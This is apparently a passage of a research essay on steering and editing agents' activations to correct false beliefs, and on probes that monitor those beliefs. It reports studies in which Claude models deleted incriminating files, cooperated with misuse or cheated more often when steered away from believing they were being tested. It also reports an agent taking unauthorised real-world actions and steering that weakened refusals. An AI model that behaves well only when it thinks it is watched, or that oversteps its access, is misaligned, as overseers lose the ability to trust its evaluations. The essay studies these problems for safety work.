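In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the mechanism. They found activations that each represent movement in one direction. The network's weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase its last steps. When two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. An inserted move therefore probably has to compete with a route that the network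 keeps rebuilding from the boxes and targets in its input.

Editing these activations directly changed a box's direction in 86.3% of cases, only slightly better than the probe's 82.5%. For the player's direction, the rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. Editing the activations that hold the next action gave rates of 98.9% and 99.7%, but that is almost the same as choosing the move for the network.

### Activations that no ordinary input produces

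Even a small edit can produce an off-distribution pattern. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary, but copying the first activation of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such copying eventually leaves the ordinary region, whatever its shape, unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common kinds of edit in transformers all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

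This is often harmless, because moving the second activation has no effect on the output if the next layer ignores it. It is dangerous when the edit activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on ordinary inputs but can affect the output once activated.

Their worked example can be put in terms of the car controller. Let scenes with a car produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and empty roads produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the two averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). In the next layer, two units respond to real cars. A third outputs

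max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The controller stops if any of the three units is above zero. On the four ordinary patterns, the third unit's sum is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so it never responds. Adding the difference to the first empty-road pattern gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit's sum is now 0.5, so the controller stops, even though both units that respond to real cars remain at zero.

Someone who only wants the car to stop might accept this, but the third unit may also feed another action, such as reversing. In an extended version of the example, a second signal of 0.8 is too weak to trigger that action alone, but triggers it when combined with the edit. An edit that passed every test at the junction could therefore cause a new error in an untested situation.

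Researchers rarely know every pathway in a real network, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added known ones to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They confirmed that the added pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, then edited activations to change a verb from singular to plural or a pronoun from "he" to "she". Finally, they switched off the added pathway to see whether the edit had depended on it.

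On the pronoun task, the edits that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the sound ones were. Using distance to the nearest ordinary activations to pick them out was therefore worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Keeping an edit small does not guarantee that it works as intended.

Checking the later layers was more informative. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This measure had an AUC of at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, with AUCs of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

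Edits trained to produce a chosen answer were especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways were easily visible, 81–100% of such edits' successes came mainly through them. REMEDI, which also trains its edit on the model's output, may run a similar risk.

The problem was much rarer in models with nothing planted. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on the verb task did, but only when the experimenters barred the search from using the directions that normally carry the answer. Ordinary edits probably have less need for unusual pathways, though this check can miss pathways that keep each neuron in range.

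Both teams tested ways to keep edits closer to normal. Grant, Han and colleagues add a penalty while they train the edit:

penalty = ½|h′ − h̄|² − ½ cos(h′, h̄)

Here h′ is the edited list of activations, and h̄ is the average over ordinary inputs for which the edited facts are actually true. The last term uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought edits closer to normal without making them less successful. In a synthetic task, it also helped edits generalize to classes left out of training.

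Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in the later layers. In GPT-2, this cut the share of trained edits that worked mainly through planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not remove the false successes of the restricted search.

### An object in the caption but not in the answer

An edit can also leave a model giving contradictory descriptions of the same scene. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested adding an object to a vision-language model's picture of a scene, which the ProjectAway team had left for future work. Using Gemma-3-27B and 108 photographs, they took a direction for an absent object, scaled it to a fifth of the length of the activations at the image's positions, and added it to those activations.

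After the edit, the absent object appeared in 87% of the captions. It appeared in none without the edit, or when the experimenters added a random direction or the direction for a different object. But when they asked questions like "Is there a pizza in the image?", the edits raised "yes" answers only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and random or unrelated directions had similar effects. So the same edit could make the model mention an object in a caption but still answer "no" when asked whether it was there.

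An agent that describes the road before choosing an action might stop for a car added this way, while one that first asks "Is there a car?" might drive on. Testing the edit with only one form of question could also give misleading results.

The effect depended heavily on which layer the experimenters edited and what input they took the direction from. Directions taken from images worked between layers 5 and 21 of the model's 62, but not at layers 29 and 37. Directions taken from the object's name did not work at the image's positions at any layer or strength they tried. So even a correct direction for "car" may fail if it comes from the wrong kind of input.

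### Models that correct themselves under steering

Language models sometimes recover from steering while it is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards an unrelated subject. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with advice about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The second attempt still mentioned an optical law, so the steering had not stopped working.

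Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies, while the four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering made its replies repetitive or incoherent. The count misses any recovery that happened without an explicit restart.

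An instruction to stop and return to the question whenever the model noticed itself drifting raised the largest model's figure from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction mainly made the model try again more often, with about the same chance of improving each time.

The restarts are weak evidence that the model detected the edit itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the same off-topic openings to continue, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did, and it could do this just by reading the openings. However, after a restart, the steered model stayed on topic better than its recent text alone would explain, and turning off 26 internal features linked to self-correction reduced the number of restarts by a quarter.

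This kind of resistance should rarely interfere with a relevant factual correction. "A car is near" is on topic for a driving agent, unlike body positions in a discussion of probability. A correction that contradicts the agent's input might still meet resistance, but McKenzie and colleagues did not test that.

### Whether a model can detect an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that an experimenter might insert a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the insertion and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an insertion in 100 trials without one.

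The model usually didn't detect weak insertions. After strong ones, it sometimes described the concept as part of its surroundings. When Lindsey inserted "dust", for example, the model reported a faint speck of dust. Someone inserting a missing fact may want a similar effect, because an agent should respond to the fact as it would to an observation.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured this difference in Gemma-3-27B. They showed it a plain grey image, inserted a concept, and asked both what it saw and whether anyone had inserted a thought. These are some of the results:

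| What they added, and where | Concept reported as seen | Insertion reported |
|---|---|---|
| Object, inside the image encoder | 43.3% | 0% |
| Object, at the image's positions (layer 5) | 62.0% | 0% |
| Object, at the image's positions (layer 21) | 46.7% | 0% |
| Random direction, at the image's positions (layer 21) | 0% | 46.0% |
| Object, where the model writes its answer (layer 37) | 22.7% | 44.7% |

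The model could report that something was wrong at the image's positions and often did for random directions, but it didn't when the added direction represented an object. The edits differed in strength as well as position, so position may not explain all of the contrast. With a real object in the image, the model correctly identified an inserted thought 2.7% of the time, down from 34.7%, which suggests that detection would be less common in ordinary scenes.

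Detection also depends on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied insertions by default, although its activations showed signs of them. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that an edit has left no trace.

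What the models are detecting is less clear. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without any edit. Four open-weight models often labelled these trials as edits too, even when told to distinguish edits from the effects of the prompt. They may have been responding to anything unusual. Replications summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) fit this reading, because models often detected that something was wrong but misidentified the concept.

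Detecting an edit doesn't protect a model from it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when they were being steered. The best model detected 95.5% of insertions when the concept had been left out of training, and none of the models reported steering on unedited inputs. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than they had before the training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Under strong steering, the untrained models often produced nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered towards.

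The most capable models Lindsey tested did best at detection, so current models may be better at it than any of these models. Better detection alone would not show whether they would reject a correction.

### Effects on unrelated behaviour

Strong steering can damage a model's general ability. At the highest strength Rivera and Africa tried, 55% of the replies from an untrained Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. In Gemma-3-27B, inserting a concept at twice the best strength could stop the model from following the required answer format. A weak edit may have no effect, so the range of usable strengths can be narrow.

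That range also varies between cases. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effects of steering change with the layer, the position in the text, the strength and the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues also found that features differed so much in sensitivity that a single strength reduced some replies to gibberish and barely affected others, so they set the strength for each feature separately. For an agent in a changing environment, a strength that worked in one scene may be wrong in the next.

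Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when it is meant to change something unrelated. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) traces this to overlap between the steering direction and the model's refusal behaviour. Steering also made models refuse harmless requests more often. Removing the overlapping part of the direction reduced the disturbance but did not fully restore the original behaviour. A developer who checks only whether the intended fact or trait has changed would miss both effects.

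One way to limit the damage is to leave most inputs unedited. *AlphaSteer* (2025) does this for steering that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its steering vector varies with the current activations, staying close to zero for harmless prompts and pointing towards refusal for malicious ones. This resembles AlphaEdit's protection of stored facts, but applies to activations instead of weights.

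This approach works only if the activations show which inputs need the edit. Harmful and harmless requests usually produce different activations in a model. A car hidden by mud on the sensor produces no such difference from an empty junction, so a filter that blocks the edit at empty junctions would also block the correction. The person or other sensor that detected the car would have to switch the edit on.

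## Can such edits make a running agent safer?

In the junction test by Tucker and colleagues, the simulator supplied the true state of the road at every step, so nothing had to detect the controller's errors. On a real road, some other system would have to detect the error, determine the true state of the road and correct the controller while the car was moving.

### What a correction system needs

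Suppose a camera on a pole monitors the junction and sends its readings to the car. A probe on the controller's activations decodes a 3% chance that another car is there, but the camera detects one. This disagreement triggers the correction. The probe could not trigger it alone, because it shows the controller's estimate but not whether that estimate is correct.

The camera also must not fail for the same reasons as the car's own sensor. If the rain that splashed mud on the sensor also blurs the camera, both may show an empty road, and then nothing triggers a correction.

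The edit then has to arrive in time. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in a second, so a person watching a screen would often be too slow. The edit itself can be very quick. A language model with 13 billion weights needs roughly 26 billion arithmetic operations for each word-piece, while reading a linear probe on 5,120 activations and adding its direction to them takes about 20,000. Most of the delay would probably come from detecting the car and sending the reading. Gradient edits take longer because they repeat their calculation (50 times per time step in the junction test).

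After the edit, checking the controller's next action before it reaches the wheels is better than reading the same probe again. The second reading is a poor check because the system chose the edit to change it. If the controller still outputs "go", the system needs a safe action to fall back on, such as braking.

### Stopping the agent, overriding it or telling it

A system that can brake when an edit fails could also brake without trying the edit. More generally, whoever knows the truth usually has simpler ways to use it:

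| Response | What the supervisor must know | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | That something is wrong | A safe way to stop |
| Override the action | The right action | Controls that accept outside commands |
| Tell the agent | The missing fact | A text input, and attention to it |
| Edit the activations | The missing fact | A representation that someone can reach and the policy uses |

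This objection is correct at the junction. Anyone who knows about the other car also knows that the right action is to stop. Editing the controller's belief adds a step that can fail.

In the lost child task, by contrast, stopping the parent would not have brought it to the child. A supervisor who knew only the child's position could not have chosen the parent's moves around the obstacles either, but correcting the parent's belief about that position was enough for it to reach the child.

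An edit has the clearest advantage when no simpler response is available. For example, a small aircraft might be flying by camera with a load hanging below it when a radar on the ground detects a cable that the camera has missed. The aircraft can't read text or stop in the air, and it has two seconds to react. The safe route depends on the wind and the swing of the load, which only the flight controller senses. Editing the controller's activations to represent a cable ahead would let it choose that route.

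A designer who foresaw this problem could have given the controller an input for the radar. If nobody foresaw it, there would be no probe for cables either, but training one afterwards is much quicker than retraining the network. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) built detectors for concepts in language models from as few as 64 labelled prompts, and steered models using directions found in the same way.

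Lack of time is a weaker reason to edit an agent's internal picture if the agent can read text. Waiting for the agent to ask a question and read the answer may take too long, but adding one sentence to its input before its next decision takes very little time.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and has a wrong belief at 1% of them. A detector catches 90% of the wrong beliefs and mistakenly flags 5% of the other steps.

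| | Steps | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | 100 | 90 |
| Correct belief | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (about 15%) are right. Most are false alarms because correct beliefs are much more common than wrong ones.

Whether it pays to edit at every flag depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of flags that are right, G the gain from an edit at a right flag, and H the harm from an edit at a wrong one. The average result per flag is pG − (1 − p)H, which is positive when

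p > H / (G + H)

If a right edit prevents a collision that would do 100 units of harm, and a wrong edit causes a needless stop that does 1 unit, only about 1% of edits must be right to break even, so this detector is good enough. If the gain and harm are equal, half the edits must be right, and the detector would have to cut its false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.9%. With p, the share of edits that are right, at about 15%, the gain from a right edit has to be at least 5.5 times the harm from a wrong one.

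These figures assume that every edit made at a correct flag works. If only half of them do, G falls by half. Where the gain was originally ten times the harm, the break-even share rises from 9% to 17%, and using this detector does more harm than good on average.

A second source of information can remove most of the wrong flags. Suppose another sensor checks each flag, confirming 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, and that its errors are independent of the detector's. That leaves 81 right flags and about 25 wrong ones, so 77% are right, but the system misses nine more wrong beliefs.

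The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system writes. If the system looks up the true state after each flag and writes that, then on a false alarm it writes what the agent already believes, and the smallest linear edit would change nothing. But a fixed push towards "a car is near" could do real harm.

Real detectors vary widely in accuracy. Beaglehole and colleagues tested theirs on Llama 3.1 8B, and their best accuracy was 94% on one set of hallucinations and 68% on another. If a detector misjudged 32% of both right and wrong beliefs in the invented example, it would correctly flag 68 wrong beliefs and mistakenly flag 3,168 right ones.

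Detectors may also fail in new situations. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes a linear probe trained to identify agents instructed to collude. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.60–0.66 in the first test and fell to 0.55–0.60 on scenarios left out of training. Earlier work on deceptive answers from a much larger model had reported 0.96 or more, so a good score on one kind of error is weak evidence of a good score on another.

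### Making the agent look again

A supervisor who suspects an error but doesn't know the truth can't write the correct fact into the agent. They could instead try to make the agent less certain, so that it gathers more information. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) tested such a method in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*.

The agent, the language model Mixtral-8x7B, repeatedly chose between two buttons that gave random rewards. It usually settled on one button after a few presses, even when both gave the same average reward. Making the model's word choice more random hardly changed this.

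To measure how undecided the agent was, the researchers generated 25 replies to the same prompt and calculated the entropy of the chosen actions. Entropy is 0 if every reply chooses the same button and about 0.69 if the replies split evenly. They then calculated a steering direction

u = Σ e(z − z̄) / Σ e

where z is the list of activations just before a decision, z̄ is the average over that run, and e is the entropy of the decision. Moments of indecision therefore count most. Subtracting the run's average removes what is particular to that run, and the method didn't work without this step.

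Adding a multiple of u while the model wrote made it switch buttons more often. In one case, the unsteered agent took a good result from Button 2 as proof that it should stay there. Given the same history, the steered agent noted that both buttons were variable and tried Button 1. Shuffling the numbers in u removed the effect. A direction calculated from the button task also worked when the prompt described slot machines.

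The main results measure how varied the agent's choices were, not whether it earned more. The direction also represents indecision between actions, which can differ from uncertainty about the world. A driver can be sure the road is empty but still undecided about which way to turn.

If steering shifts the log odds of a belief, as Bigelow and colleagues propose, a supervisor could make a more targeted edit by moving a doubtful belief towards even odds, so that new observations determine whether the agent keeps it. This would require a steering direction for that particular belief, which their work on personas does not supply.

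A second look helps only if it can reveal something new. In the earlier example, a report of "clear" from the muddy sensor lowered the controller's estimate from 20% to 2.6%. A second "clear" report from the same sensor would lower it to 0.3%, so the controller would become more confident in its mistake. It would have to use another sensor or move to where it could see better.

A second look can be worthwhile even when an edit is not. Suppose correcting an error gains 4 units and a wrong edit loses 1. Editing at all 585 flags then gains 360 units and loses 495. If a second look uses up 0.2 units and always finds the truth, looking again at every flag gains the same 360 and uses up 117. The supervisor could also order the second look directly, so steering is mainly useful when the agent is better placed to decide where to look.

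Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that even good tools for reading activations could miss an agent's overconfidence, because a model need not represent the fact that it is overconfident. Hua would rather train models to be better calibrated, perhaps with forecasting questions, but worries that models that forecast well may still misjudge their own work.

### Reading a belief without changing it

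A probe can also be useful as a monitor. It reads the agent's belief and alerts a person or another program, which can then stop the agent or give it information. Since a monitor doesn't change the activations, it can't cause the side effects of an edit.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a monitor that reads whole statements from a language model's activations. When the model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the monitor has to recover which names and jobs appear and who does which job. Separate probes first find the names, jobs, foods and countries. The monitor then matches each job, food or country to a name, using a part of the activations that marks which words belong together. To check that this part has that role, the researchers swapped it between two people, and the model's answers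 about them swapped too.

Each test text gave three facts about each of two people. The researchers compared the probes with asking the model directly. They scored each method by dividing the number of facts in both its answer and the true list by the number in at least one of them. An answer with five of the six facts right and one wrong would score 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
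|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the last three rows, the model's answers became wrong, but its internal record of the text stayed mostly intact. Reading an agent's activations can therefore work when asking it what it believes fails. The probes were less reliable on complete descriptions, getting all six facts right in only 55% of the short stories.

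This monitor covers a tiny world, with 14 to 60 options for each kind of fact. When the text included three people, the monitor no longer clearly distinguished the second from the third. It also detects only what is in the text, which may be untrue, so it can reveal that an agent neglected something it observed, but not that the agent failed to observe something.

A larger world also makes it harder to know where in the text to read the model's activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on texts in which objects move between boxes. Probes did not recover the contents of all the boxes from the activations at the last word-piece. A monitor that reads only that position could wrongly indicate that the model has lost track of an object.

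Newer monitors don't need a list of possible facts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one network to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. The researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so they checked these findings with other methods.

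Such monitors may become more important as models do more of their reasoning in activations instead of written steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work by Ramjee, who planted a hidden fault in a model that reasons this way and found that probes detected the bad reasoning even when the final answer looked fine.

### The belief that a situation is a test

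Safety teams already edit language models' belief that they are being tested. Models increasingly recognise safety tests and may behave better as a result. To find out, researchers steer a model away from this belief and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes an experiment in which the model faced 100 invented situations that gave it a chance to do wrong, such as by deleting evidence against itself. In over 80% of them, the model said the situation looked like a test, and it never misbehaved.

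The researchers then suppressed 14 directions one at a time. They had found ten with sparse autoencoders, including one for fake or suspicious content, and calculated the other four from pairs of sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain it.

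Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases, in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research. Misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In longer conversations, the steered model followed harmful instructions more often but did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering, which suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

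The edits may have changed more than the belief. The directions might combine "this is a test" with "behave ethically", though Anthropic thinks this unlikely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. Steering may also have made the model reason less well. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas unsteered models usually reason about such an act first. The researchers also chose the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effects that left the model coherent.

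Later models gave different results. Hua describes the same kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, where steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misbehaviour. Either the model's good behaviour no longer depended on believing it was in a test, or the steering didn't remove that belief. Hua suggests steering several layers at once until the model never mentions a test. One reply to Hua was that even this might not be enough, because the steering could make the model less willing to say it is in a test without removing the belief.

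Anthropic also examined Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, suppressing the belief increased misbehaviour, most of all cooperation with human misuse. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that suppression also increased that model's cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

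By November, attention had shifted to how often models believe they are being evaluated. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this belief appeared to shape a decision in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour would change without the belief.

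Written statements can shift a model's belief that it is being tested more than steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker more often when a situation looks like a test. Telling the model it was not being tested reduced the marker almost to zero, more than any of the steering methods did. Telling it that it was in deployment had a weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also test a deployed model.

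Telling a recent model one sentence about its environment may be enough to make it cheat less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's rate of cheating on a task fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

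Steering may have an advantage over a written denial when the aim is to hide the truth from a model, because the denial may make the model suspicious. But a model that noticed the steering would have new evidence that it was in a test. Rivera and Africa therefore warn evaluators not to assume that models can't detect steering. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year of experiments on many models and found messy evidence about whether models can detect steering without special training.

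The edits in these experiments also introduce a false belief instead of correcting one, because they make the model believe it is not in a test when it is. The experiments show that changing a model's belief about its situation can sometimes change its behaviour, but the change made these models less safe.

A developer could try the reverse and steer a deployed model towards believing that it is in a test. That false belief could be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. An agent in that position needs to tell which systems are real, and steering it towards a general belief that it is in a test would make that harder.

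### Steering in a released product

Anthropic planned to use steering in a public model, though not to correct a belief. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would limit the model's help with building highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic might use steering vectors, prompt changes or a light form of fine-tuning to do this, and would not tell users. The wiki article *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* says this was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

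Within 48 hours, after strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to an older model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The complaint was about secrecy, so the episode provides little evidence about whether the steering worked. But a visible switch has a practical advantage, because users know that something has changed and can judge the answer accordingly.

Anthropic could consider steering because it runs the model itself. Someone who runs a model with downloadable weights can also read and edit its activations. Customers without access to the activations can only tell the agent what it missed, override it or stop it.

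Experiments on agents have tested parts of a correction system separately. Tucker and colleagues needed no detector, and the detector that Zhou and colleagues built for robots had no outside source of truth. A full test would make a sensor fail without warning and supply the missing fact from a second sensor that is sometimes late or wrong. It would measure the time from the failure to the corrected action and count the needless edits. It would also compare editing with a system that receives the same information and stops the agent, because an edit is worth its risks only if it works better than stopping.
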